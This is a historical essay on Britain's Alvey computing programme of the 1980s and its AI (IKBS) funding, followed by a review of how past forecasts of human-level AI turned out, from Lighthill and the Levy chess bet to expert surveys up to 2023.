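The Alvey report reached ministers in September 1982, and the government responded on 28 April 1983. Its statement in Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, accepted the main technical areas but rejected the committee's request that the government pay 90% of a firm's costs on projects whose results had to be shared widely. Ministers thought that a company paying only a tenth of the costs might do research for its own sake, so they set the rate at 50% for every industrial project.

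Lord Avebury, a Liberal peer, calculated that this reduced the government's share from £234 million to £200 million. He also objected that companies would have less reason to pay half if they had to share the results. His worry was reasonable, because the terms required companies to share know-how with their partners and to license results to others in the programme.

Under the Alvey Programme, universities would do £50 million of research and companies £300 million, with the government paying for all of the university research and half of the company research. The total was £200 million of public money and £150 million from industry. In Keliher's account of the final agreement, the Department of Industry contributed £110 million, SERC £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million. The departments had to find this money within their existing budgets for the next few years, so Alvey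 mostly redirected public money rather than adding to it.

The table gives Keliher's figures in millions of pounds. The last column includes the companies' share, which he estimated by assuming they matched what the government paid them.

| Area | Abingdon plan, January 1982 | Alvey report, 1982 | Spending to June 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and tools for designing them | 110 | 115 | 132 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 | 54 |
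| Human-machine interfaces | 5 | 44 | 48 |
| IKBS | 30 | 26 | 51 |
| Demonstrators | 30 | 58 | 43 |
| Communications | 8 | 19 | 5 |
| Education | none | 20 | none |
| Management and other | 37 | none listed | none listed |
| Total | 250 | 352 | 333 |

The education money disappeared because the government had already announced a separate scheme. A written answer in Hansard gives the scheme's provision for 1983–84 as 70 new university posts and 1,000 extra postgraduate studentships.

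### How small the AI share was

Under the Abingdon plan, IKBS was to lead the programme and receive £30 million for research and another £30 million for demonstrators, together 24% of the total. The Alvey report gave it £26 million, about 7%, and opened the demonstrators to other technologies. IKBS was the only one of the four main technologies whose allocation fell, although the total budget grew by £100 million.

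Keliher attributes this to the committee's makeup. IKBS researchers worked mainly in universities, which had one member on the committee, and some of the most powerful people involved opposed making IKBS a priority. The chip makers were much better represented. Lobbying may not be the whole explanation, since chip research needs expensive equipment and logic programming needs little more than a computer. But the Abingdon participants knew this and had still planned to spend a quarter of the money on IKBS.

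IKBS received a larger share of spending than the report had proposed, reaching about 15% by June 1987. One of Keliher's sources suggested that the directorate had moved money from the demonstrators to IKBS work. AI's share of the spending depends on what one counts as AI. Of the £33 million of public money in the IKBS budget, about £17 million went on new computer designs, many of which were meant to run several processors at once. Excluding those, the government spent £16 million on IKBS, or 8% of its £202 million. Most people would also call speech recognition and image processing AI, but the programme put them under human-machine interfaces. Including both these and the computer designs brings AI's share to about 23%.

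Even by the higher figure, more than three-quarters of the public money was for work other than AI. Alvey as a whole is therefore a poor measure of what Britain spent on AI, or of whether AI research succeeded.

### How a project worked

Oakley left SERC to run the programme from a new directorate in the Department of Industry. The directorate was small and staffed by civil servants and people on loan from companies and research laboratories. Each technology had its own director, and Thomas, who had helped Clarke resist SERC's cuts, took charge of IKBS.

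A project usually began when a director published a strategy setting out the research needed for the programme. Firms and universities then formed a consortium and applied. The directorate judged the application with help from advisory committees and outside researchers, and the partners had to agree on who would own the results. Once work started, a monitoring officer reported on its progress. According to Hansard (1984), the directorate had received more than 200 applications by April 1984 and had just announced its first major contract.

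Suppose two firms and a university proposed a project costing £1 million, with £800,000 of the work in the firms and £200,000 in the university. The government would pay all of the university's costs and half of the firms' costs, a total of £600,000. The firms would pay the other £400,000.

Many projects did not follow this pattern. Keliher counted 103 in IKBS, more than in any other area, but only 47 of them joined companies with universities. Another 49 were purely academic and seven purely industrial. The research was not always pre-competitive either. Systems Designers, a software company, already sold POPLOG, an AI programming system that researchers at Sussex University had developed. POPLOG had more than 600 licensed sites worldwide, and Alvey approved two projects, costing over £280,000, to improve it.

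The companies strongly influenced what Alvey funded. Keliher found that each area's strategy reflected the interests of the people who wrote it, which meant chip manufacturers and the Ministry of Defence for chips, and academics for IKBS. GEC, Plessey and ICL together received about £46 million, roughly a third of the public money that went to firms. They were among the few British companies able to do some of this research, so their share is not proof of favouritism. But several people told Keliher that the directorate had sometimes approved projects on the basis of fair shares, or funded whoever applied first.

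Ostler, who worked for the directorate that succeeded Alvey's, thought that Oakley presided over the programme more than he directed it. Oakley let long meetings drift towards agreement. He accepted the committee's four areas without much question, although he called one of them, human-machine interfaces, "something of a ragbag". Ostler contrasted him with Lighthill, whose strong theory of what AI was had damaged the field. A director with no theory may have been better for AI researchers, because other scientists decided most of what the programme funded.

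The Alvey directorate hurt its IKBS researchers by buying them GEC's new and untried British computer, the Series 63, in bulk and purely out of patriotism. Edinburgh had spent the early 1970s asking for an American computer. Oakley later called the purchase "an expensive mistake", but Ostler points out that he never says how much money or researchers' time it wasted.

Universities still benefited from the IKBS programme. Imperial College and Edinburgh took part in more of its projects than any others, and Keliher's provisional figures put Edinburgh's funding at about £1.4 million. The programme also sent company employees for six months' training at Imperial or the Turing Institute in Glasgow, which Michie had helped to found. Thirty-six people had completed the training by May 1987.

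### The social security demonstrator

The large demonstrators were meant to show what the new technologies could do together, and to give researchers a customer to work for. The directorate invited big companies to suggest projects and received 22 proposals. It paid for studies of seven and chose four: a system for social security, mobile terminals for cellular radio, a word processor that took dictation, and a project to link product design to manufacturing. It later added a fifth, on connecting different makes of computer.

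The social security project depended most directly on expert-system methods. ICL, the software company Logica, the Department of Health and Social Security and three universities planned to put all the rules and practices of the benefits system into a set of knowledge bases. The project was to last five years and cost £7 million, with Alvey paying half.

Benefits were a sensible choice of subject because Parliament and the department had already written down many of the rules, so the builders needed to learn less from experts. Eligibility may depend on a person's age, savings, rent and household, which a program can collect one at a time. But a benefits office also has to decide what counts as a household, and written rules rarely settle every case.

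The benefit rules also changed. In 1986 Parliament passed an act to replace supplementary benefit, one of the main payments for people on low incomes, with a new benefit from April 1988. The programmers therefore faced the same problem as the engineers who maintained XCON, but Parliament set the date when they would have to start again.

Some of the department's staff saw the system as a threat to their jobs, as bank clerks had seen cash machines. In July 1987 the team demonstrated part of it in Oxford. The project leader, Charlie Foreman, told *New Scientist* that the "basic dream" was for people to use machines in libraries and hypermarkets to find out what benefits they were entitled to. When Keliher wrote his account that autumn, less than a year of Alvey's five remained. The team had shown that parts of the idea worked, but had not put the whole benefits system on a computer.

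In a much smaller IKBS project, Cambridge University and a company called High Level Hardware set out to adapt the company's Orion computer for fast logical reasoning, at a cost of almost £130,000. Nine months later the research assistant and a programmer had both left, and the partners never finished the project. Alvey could pay for research, but experienced AI staff were scarce, and a project this small could depend on two people.

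### What the name IKBS promised

Keliher says that people in the field widely understood "intelligent knowledge based systems" (IKBS) to be another name for AI. The new name was useful in 1982, when many British officials still associated "artificial intelligence" with the Lighthill report. It also changed what researchers were offering, since the Alvey report defined an IKBS as a system that "uses inference to apply knowledge to perform a task". A program can meet this definition without being intelligent in general. The IKBS projects included one program that advises on pensions and another that monitors a helicopter's gearbox.

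This promise was much more modest than Simon's and Minsky's. The Alvey report gave no date for a machine that could do whatever a person can, and its case for IKBS did not depend on such a machine. The report kept some of the old ambition, since it also predicted progress from "machine processes more akin to human thought processes". Many of the university researchers hoped for the same thing.

The report's aims for IKBS were also vague. They were to promote research in all aspects of the subject, ensure that development followed, and stimulate the production of prototypes. Keliher complains that neither the report nor the later strategy said what any of this was for. Unlike DARPA's speech programme, Alvey's IKBS work had no target that anyone could check, so its supporters would find it hard to prove that it deserved more money.

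Both the Abingdon workshop and the Alvey report had planned IKBS as a ten-year effort, but the government had agreed to pay for only five years. In November 1984 Oakley was already worried that companies were doing too little IKBS research, and described the work so far as "very scrappy". Applications then picked up, and by the following year the directorate had approved 72 projects in the programme's research themes. When Ostler took over IKBS at the successor directorate in 1988, he found that people there had completely forgotten the ten-year plan.

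## What the Alvey Programme achieved and why it was not renewed

The Alvey Programme revived British AI research and got companies and universities to work together, but it led to few successful products and did not rescue the British computer industry. In January 1988 ministers rejected a plan for a larger successor and approved a much smaller one, mainly because they had already committed money to European research and no longer wanted to subsidise industry at home. Disappointment with AI played little part in the decision.

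### Research and trained people

Alvey's AI work, which the programme called IKBS, got the most favourable evaluation. Erik Arnold, a consultant at Booz, Allen and Hamilton, reviewed its history, achievements and weaknesses. *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989), an article in *Kybernetes*, reports that he found it a big success in reviving AI in Britain. The article adds that when Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, Britain had very few AI scientists and probably only one university department that could do such research. This understates the starting point, since AI research had continued at several universities in the 1970s, and so exaggerates the revival. But the field had clearly grown, with 103 projects by 1987.

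An industrialist told Keliher that only 700 or 800 specialists had been available to work on Alvey at the start, and more than 2,000 a few years later. This was one person's estimate, and Alvey was not the only cause of the increase. The education ministry was also spending an extra £100 million over three years, partly to treble the number of specialist graduates. Stansell reported in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* that Alvey was also praised for attracting leading scientists back to Britain.

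Keeping these people together required more money. Research-policy groups at Sussex and Manchester studied Alvey while it ran, and *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989) describes their method. In October 1987 both groups warned that research teams were already breaking up and that Britain could lose a substantial part of the programme's potential benefits. Real-time evaluation can catch such a problem in time to act on it, but it is less suited to judging products, which may take years to reach the market. The final report, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991), came out three years after ministers made their decision.

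### Collaboration

Ostler wrote that collaboration was widely seen as Alvey's most distinctive legacy. The programme's consortia brought together researchers who would not otherwise have met. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Brian Oakley, who had directed the programme, credited it with better relations between industry and universities, a pool of highly skilled technologists, and new techniques in industry.

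Ostler found no evidence that collaboration made companies adopt new technology faster. Collaboration also had limits within research, where different committees oversaw the closely related subjects of speech and language. Three years after Alvey, nobody could design a joint project that both committees would support. Oakley admitted that he had been so keen on cooperation that he did not insist on one partner leading each project. He later realised that weak management tends to produce weak cooperation.

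### Products and the state of the industry

In November 1985 a minister told Parliament to expect a range of prototype software within two years, including two large sets of tools for teams of programmers, with products to follow "in due course" (Hansard, 1985). In 1990 Ostler judged that Alvey's software research was no closer to giving industry development methods it could adopt. Oakley conceded that the programme had not yet led to many commercially successful products, and blamed Britain's high interest rates for discouraging companies from investing.

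High interest rates are plausibly part of the explanation, but some companies gave up before they had anything to sell. Plessey suspended work on the word processor that was supposed to take dictation. In August 1987 GEC dropped several chip projects, including one worth £8.6 million, and said it did not know what the government would do after Alvey. GEC stood to gain from a successor programme, so it had a reason to say this. But it kept a project on chips that could be used in defence and aerospace, where it already had customers.

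*Expert systems in UK business*, a survey by the consultants d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, is the best evidence on AI products. It updated a report they had prepared for the Alvey directorate in 1984. They approached five organisations they had visited in 1983, five more users of expert systems, and five service companies. They chose organisations likely to have interesting experience, and left out the banks, which they thought were not ready to talk.

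The most experienced teams had 8 to 12 expert systems in use, and these teams all belonged to suppliers or giant corporations. A slightly larger group had two to five. Some companies famous in the field had not put any into use. A typical system took between three months and two years of one person's time to build. British companies mostly built their systems with cheap software for personal computers, and expensive American workstations had made little impact.

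These numbers are rough. The consultants had picked promising companies, which would make expert systems look more common than they were, but companies also kept their most valuable systems secret, which would have the opposite effect. The survey measured what businesses were using, whether or not Alvey had paid for the research behind it. It still shows how far British practice was from the claims people made for AI. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins wrote that nothing in business use was remotely like human reasoning, and that managers were getting contradictory advice about what an expert system was. But they did not conclude that the technology had failed. Users were often delighted to see on a screen expertise that nobody had written down before, and the people building the systems were "tremendously optimistic".

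Britain's position in the wider computer industry did not improve. Ostler wrote in 1990 that the country had less of an advanced chip industry than when Alvey began. Alastair Macdonald, a senior official at the Department of Trade and Industry, told Ringrose that several of the companies involved were not half as strong as they had been in 1981 and 1982. The companies might have done even worse without Alvey, so their decline does not prove that the programme had no effect.

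Measuring Alvey's effect requires knowing which projects the companies would have paid for themselves. Bill Fawcett, who ran the chip programme, said that if GEC and Plessey would not have done the work without a subsidy, then either they or Alvey must have been wrong about what was worth doing. A subsidy can still make sense if the benefits of the research go mostly to other people, but Fawcett's remark suggests that the directorate had not decided whether it was paying for that kind of research.

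### The auditors

The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (March 1988) examined how officials had run the programme, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee followed with its own report. Between them, the investigators read confidential papers and internal audits and questioned senior officials. Ringrose summarises both reports as very damning. They criticised the directorate's financial management, its reluctance to take experts' advice, and its weak monitoring of projects. The committee particularly disliked the directorate's "hands off" approach.

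The directorate committed 90% of its £200 million within 21 months because industry wanted a quick start, and this speed may be one reason for the weak monitoring. The auditors' criticisms were about administration and did not show that the research was poor. They came out two months after ministers had rejected the larger successor, so the published reports cannot have caused that decision.

### The Bide committee's plan

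Because Alvey had committed its money so early, academics began planning a successor before the programme was half over. In February 1986 Sir Austin Bide, the chairman of the drug company Glaxo, began leading a committee on what should follow. Unlike the original Alvey committee, it included customers of the computer industry, such as Barclays Bank and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's.

The committee reported in November 1986 and asked for more than £1 billion over five years, of which the government would pay £425 million. About half of the total was for research, including IKBS, and the other half was for applying the results. The committee suggested projects such as railway signalling software that engineers could prove safe, and electronic payment in shops. Competing banks might develop a system together and then all use it.

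This was a sensible response to the complaint that Alvey produced research but few products, but it was harder for Margaret Thatcher's government to accept. Officials had won support for Alvey by presenting it as pre-competitive research, and now the committee wanted public money for work much closer to a sale.

Civil servants strongly influenced the plan. Several attended the committee as "ex-officio" members, and officials helped draft the report. Bide told Ringrose that people had decided what to do before the committee started work. The report recommended an organisation very like the Alvey directorate, with some of the same staff.

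### ESPRIT and the delay

Ministers had an alternative in ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme. By April 1987, British groups were taking part in 145 of its 204 approved projects. In October 1985, a minister had already said that the government would have to assess any further British programme in light of plans for European collaboration (Hansard, 1985).

ESPRIT and a British programme also competed for the same money. The Treasury was introducing a rule that charged Britain's share of any increase in European research spending to the department responsible for the subject. Suppose the DTI had £50 million a year for computing research at home, and Britain's share of European spending on computing rose by £20 million. The DTI would then have £30 million left for its own programmes, unless it persuaded the Treasury to restore some of the £20 million.

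Geoffrey Pattie, the minister for information technology, called the Bide report "impressive and constructive" and suggested that work could start by Easter 1987. But he put the report aside until the European Community had agreed its research budget, which took until July, largely because Britain held out for a smaller one. A civil servant told Keliher that Thatcher objected to any increase in Community spending while so much of it went on farm subsidies, not to the research itself.

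Pattie seems to have wanted a successor to Alvey. In March 1987 he told Keliher that he was "cautiously optimistic" about keeping research at about its existing level. Two officials later told Ringrose that by April Pattie had approved all the money requested for applications and some of the money for research. Both had been involved with the Bide committee, so they were not neutral, but Pattie's own comment supports their account. He still needed Thatcher's approval and decided to ask for it after the June election, but she dismissed him after winning it.

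The department's new ministers, Lord Young and Kenneth Clarke, wanted government to do less for industry. Clarke told the Alvey conference in July that companies should pay more of the cost as research got closer to the market, and he put off a decision on the Bide report. In November the government was still considering the report as part of a review of all the department's research (Hansard, 1987).

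Young announced the result in January 1988. Companies would have to take more responsibility for their own research, and those that needed help should look to Europe first. The DTI would still fund a limited amount of research, for example where the benefits were widespread. Young pointed out that the government had already agreed to support the second phase of ESPRIT, which would cost his department about £200 million.

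### What replaced Alvey

The DTI put £29 million over three years into a new national programme, and SERC, the research council, added £55 million. The Ministry of Defence dropped out to concentrate on military research. If SERC spent its money over the same three years, the average yearly amounts, not adjusted for inflation, were roughly as follows.

| Source of public money | Alvey, a year | New programme, a year |
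|---|---|---|
| DTI | £22 million | £10 million |
| SERC | £10 million | £18 million |
| Ministry of Defence | £8 million | none |
| Total | £40 million | £28 million |

On these figures the total fell by 30%, but SERC's contribution rose. Its money had gone to universities under Alvey, so the cut probably fell mostly on companies. Ostler wrote that the government had cut off 90% of the money for collaboration within Britain, which is hard to reconcile with the table or with his own figures. He compared Alvey's £200 million over five years with less than £60 million over three for the main part of the new programme, a cut of about half in annual funding.

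Companies also faced tighter limits on how much of their costs the government would pay, which Ostler thought was why few of them applied. In December 1988, though, a minister called the response "most encouraging" (Hansard, 1988). He also said Alvey would continue until 1991–92, because projects already under way could run on after the programme stopped approving new ones.

ESPRIT became the main source of support. Officials contacted researchers who might suit a European project, helped them apply, and lobbied for them in Brussels. By November 1988, 128 British organisations had won contracts in the second phase, 68 of them for the first time. The British programme was left to fill what Macdonald called "Esprit cracks". The MP Dr Bray complained in April that ending Alvey had left a "void" in support for applying new techniques (Hansard, 1988). He had a point, because the European Commission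 chose which projects to fund and British officials had to plan around its choices.

### Why ministers did not renew Alvey

The documents best support two explanations for why Alvey was not renewed, European funding and a change in industrial policy, which reinforced each other. Young had a reason to stop paying for British programmes, and he could offer ESPRIT in their place. The Treasury's rule also made it expensive to fund both ESPRIT and British programmes.

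Dislike of near-market research only partly explains the decision, because ministers approved the second phase of ESPRIT, which was more commercial than the first. They seem to have objected less to near-market research itself than to a large British programme of subsidies for it. Sir John Fairclough, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought by contrast that Alvey's pre-competitive research was too far from the market to help the economy, so no successor could easily have satisfied both him and Clarke.

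The policy changed later than Ringrose suggests. She notes that the DTI's spending on information technology research fell from £35.7 million in 1984–85 to a planned £14.9 million in 1986–87. But her figures list Alvey separately, and its spending rose by £23 million over the same period. Combined spending therefore rose slightly, from £41.2 million to £43.4 million. The department was still funding this research in 1986, and the decisive change came after Young arrived.

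Timothy Walker, who ran the new programme, made the best case for not renewing Alvey. He argued that if Alvey had reduced the barriers to collaboration, it had done its job, and if it had not, trying again would not help. But his argument depends on companies and universities continuing to work together without the money. Ostler replied that researchers need to know that support will last, and that the government had created a research community and then cut off most of its funds.

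Rivalry between departments explains what happened to the directorate better than it explains the rejection of the Bide plan. Other officials resented the directorate's independence, and in November 1987 the DTI put Walker, a civil servant, in charge and brought it under normal control. SERC, which had helped to pay for Alvey, learned of the appointment only five days before Walker started. But officials were not the ones who decided to reject the Bide plan. Several of them had worked hard for it, and Ringrose, whose thesis is about how officials compete for budgets, found that ministers were making the main decisions themselves by then.

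There is very little evidence that disappointment with AI contributed to the decision not to renew the programme. Arnold evaluated the AI work favourably, and the Bide committee wanted to continue it. Macdonald recalled ministers thinking that information technology had "had its turn" and that space and biotechnology deserved money too. He also mentioned the weakness of the companies, so disappointment with British industry did play some part. In the same White Paper, Young ended support schemes for microelectronics, software products and fibre optics, none of which depended on whether AI worked.

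### Whether this was an AI winter

The Alvey Programme was not renewed mainly because British industrial policy changed. Ministers were cutting support for computing of every kind, and they would probably have made the same decision if Alvey had contained no AI. The programme ended at about the same time as the American cuts and the collapse of the market for expert systems, but it was not part of the same winter, because a winter requires disappointment with AI.

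AI may still have lost some of its standing. The new programme had three technical areas (devices, systems architecture and systems engineering), so IKBS no longer had its own heading. Research on vision and speech came under systems architecture, and Ostler was responsible for IKBS within the new organisation until 1990. AI work therefore continued, but without the separate strategy and director that Alvey had given it.

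## How past forecasts of AI turned out

Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s who forecast human-level AI were wrong by decades. Sceptics did better for about twenty-five years, and then several of their claims failed too. Since about 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI systems' test scores more often than overestimated them.

### Lighthill's forecasts for the years to 1997

Lighthill's 1972 survey, in the volume by Lighthill and colleagues, has a section on the next twenty-five years, which makes him one of the few early sceptics whose forecasts had a deadline. They are still hard to score, partly because they are vague. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to be judged, and Lighthill admitted that his own was "unspecific in matters of detail". Also, some claims now treated as his predictions described the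 situation in 1972 or reported other people's views.

| Claim | What kind of claim it was | Verdict | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will split into separate fields | Lighthill's own forecast | Unclear, since the split was partial | 1997, then reversed in the 2010s |
| No general learning system with a large store of knowledge before 2001 | Other people's view, which he used as evidence | Right | End of 2000 |
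| Handwritten characters are "completely out of reach" | Description of 1972 | Wrong as a forecast | Mid-1990s |
| Machines can learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary | Description of 1972 | Wrong as a forecast | By 1997 |
| Poor prospects for versatile, commercially valuable machine translation | Lighthill's own forecast | Unclear for 1997, wrong later | 2010s |
| The 1970s are too early for teaching machines that converse | Lighthill's own forecast | Right | 1980 |

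The forecast that mattered most to Lighthill's argument was that AI would split into separate subjects. He expected automation research to merge with engineering, and brain research with psychology and neurobiology, while general work on robots and problem solving lost prestige and then money. Much of this happened. By the mid-1990s, researchers on speech, vision and neural networks had their own conferences and often avoided the name AI. But universities still taught AI as a single subject, and AI societies continued. The split reversed in the 2010s, when similar neural networks became the main method for speech, vision, translation and game playing.

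The claim about general learning systems was right by a margin of about twenty years, because the first systems that clearly fit the description are the large language models of around 2020. The scientists who had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s were badly wrong.

Lighthill did worse on recognition. In the mid-1990s banks began using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and in 1997 an ordinary personal computer could take dictation from someone speaking continuously, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. His forecast for translation is harder to judge, because he did not say how good a program had to be to count as commercially valuable. Companies sold rough translation software throughout the twenty-five years his forecast covered, and in December 1997 the search engine AltaVista began translating web pages for free. Translations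 that people would trust for everyday use on almost any subject arrived about twenty years later.

In each of these cases, machines improved by learning from large numbers of examples. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would restrict such learning to very small problems. He saw some value in studying neural networks that could classify and generalise, but he treated this as brain research and did not connect it with reading or speech. He also warned that software might never match the brain's ability to organise itself. He put no date on that warning and refused to speculate about anything after 2000, so it would be unfair to judge him by what happened in the 2020s.

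### The chess bets

The forecast about chess is easier to score because two of Lighthill's critics bet money on it. In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives Levy's account of what followed. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. Donald Michie took half of the bet, leaving McCarthy with the £250 stake he mentioned in his review of Lighthill's survey. Other AI researchers joined later, and the total reached £1,250.

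By 1973 Levy expected to win even if the bet ran for another ten years. He doubted that a program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and added that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". He cited the lack of conceptual progress in more than twenty years of work. PaperBackSwap, a bookselling site, reprints the passage.

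Levy won the bet. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that a formal match had seemed pointless until 1977, because no program was good enough. In August 1978 he beat CHESS 4.7, the strongest program of the day, in Toronto. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the score as 3.5 to 1.5.

Levy would probably have won a ten-year extension too, but only narrowly. Programs began beating some of the top human players in the late 1980s, and Levy lost to Deep Thought in 1989. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, two months before Lighthill's twenty-five years ended.

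McCarthy's predicted date was about eleven years too early, and Levy's remark about science fiction held true for twenty-four years. Levy was probably right that chess programming had produced few new concepts. But he assumed that programs needed new concepts to improve, when most of the improvement they needed could come from searching further on faster machines. McCarthy had made the same assumption about master-level play.

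### Whether early optimism was typical

Simon's and Minsky's failed forecasts are so well known that people often take them for the view of the whole field. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy is the best check on this, because he found the original sources of many predictions and read them in context. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers exaggerate some of the best-known examples. For instance, when Simon wrote that machines would be capable of any work a man can do, he was arguing that people would still hold many of the jobs, because machines would have a bigger advantage in other work.

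The statistician I. J. Good was at least as optimistic as Simon and Minsky, and he kept revising his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted it for 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his central estimate moved from 1979 to 1994, and the predicted wait grew from 20 years to about 24.

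Other leading figures in computing did not share this optimism. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy also tried and failed to change Pierce's mind.

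Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described himself as only slightly more optimistic than Pierce. In 1963 he wrote that research on neural networks had a long-range future, but he did not expect spectacular results from it for a decade or two. This was one of the best forecasts of the period. He also warned that people tend to extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their predictions are usually too conservative.

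Hardly anyone quotes Shannon's forecast, and most of his colleagues published none. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained nothing about how soon human-level AI might arrive. He suspects that sceptical researchers had less reason than optimists to write about the question. This can badly distort the record. Suppose that in 1965 ten out of a hundred researchers expected human-level AI within twenty years. If half of those ten published a forecast but only one in eighteen of the other ninety did, a historian would find five bold forecasts and five cautious ones and might conclude that the field was evenly divided, while popular writers would mostly quote the bold ones.

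A survey avoids much of this problem because it also reaches people who would never have volunteered a forecast. The earliest known survey on human-level AI dates from 1972, when Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore rejected the kind of early date that Simon and Minsky had famously predicted. But 59% expected success by 2022, which was too early. The survey also came after several disappointing years, so it doesn't show what the same people would have answered in 1960.

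After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser used contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from the growth of computing power. He thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. The failure of that market is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of general intelligence, which few people were making.

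Muehlhauser also asked what he would have believed at the time. He guessed that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon, he might well have accepted the hype. After more than 40 hours, his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. He was guessing with hindsight, but a careful funder in the 1960s could have found respectable sceptics.

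### Collections of dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to measure how well people forecast AI. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested two popular jokes about the field. The first, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying of old age, did not hold up. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. They found some support for the second, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future,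 as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how someone had reached a prediction rather than who they were. An AI researcher who used a model counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions.

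| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People working directly on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already believed it would succeed soon. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and some of the groups are very small.

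The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. By 2012, a prediction from the 1960s could have failed only if its deadline was less than about fifty years away. A 1965 forecast of "sixty years" could not yet have failed. Failed forecasts would therefore have short deadlines even if most forecasters had been cautious.

The database is also not a fair sample of opinion. Michie's survey of 67 people seems to appear in it as one prediction. In an edited version with 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The organisation that collected the forecasts had links to the last two.

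*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) followed this up with five case studies: the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, Dreyfus's criticism, the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program cannot understand language, Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's claims about how advanced AI would behave. According to Armstrong's summary, the cases illustrate that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. Five predictions that are famous partly for being bold are a poor basis for estimating how often experts are wrong, but they are more useful for studying how people went wrong.

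### What AI researchers answered in surveys

Surveys became common in the 2010s. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counted 19 since 1972 that asked when human-level AI would arrive, and its own 2019 survey gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2060. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Levermore (2023) gives the median forecast from a large 2016 survey as 2056, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the follow-up surveys from 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey was the largest of these, with 2,778 respondents according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

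| When asked | Median date for human-level AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Between 1992 and 2022 | 20 to 50 |
| 2012–13 | Between 2040 and 2050 | 27 to 38 |
| 2016 | 2056 | 40 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The surveys differed in their definitions and respondents, so small changes between them mean little. Still, researchers were giving later dates in the second half of the 2010s, just as the methods behind today's language models were starting to work. Their median then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out between the two. AI had not made 13 years of progress in that time, so researchers had either missed what was already happening in the first survey or overreacted to it in the second.

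The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016, researchers asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median of 40 years, while others asked for the chance of it within 40 years said 30%. The inconsistency was bigger in the 2023 survey, run by AI Impacts. AI Impacts asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the dates should be close, but the medians were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

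80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out another oddity in the same survey. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI would outdo people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These estimates cannot both be carefully thought out. Many respondents had probably not considered the question before the survey.

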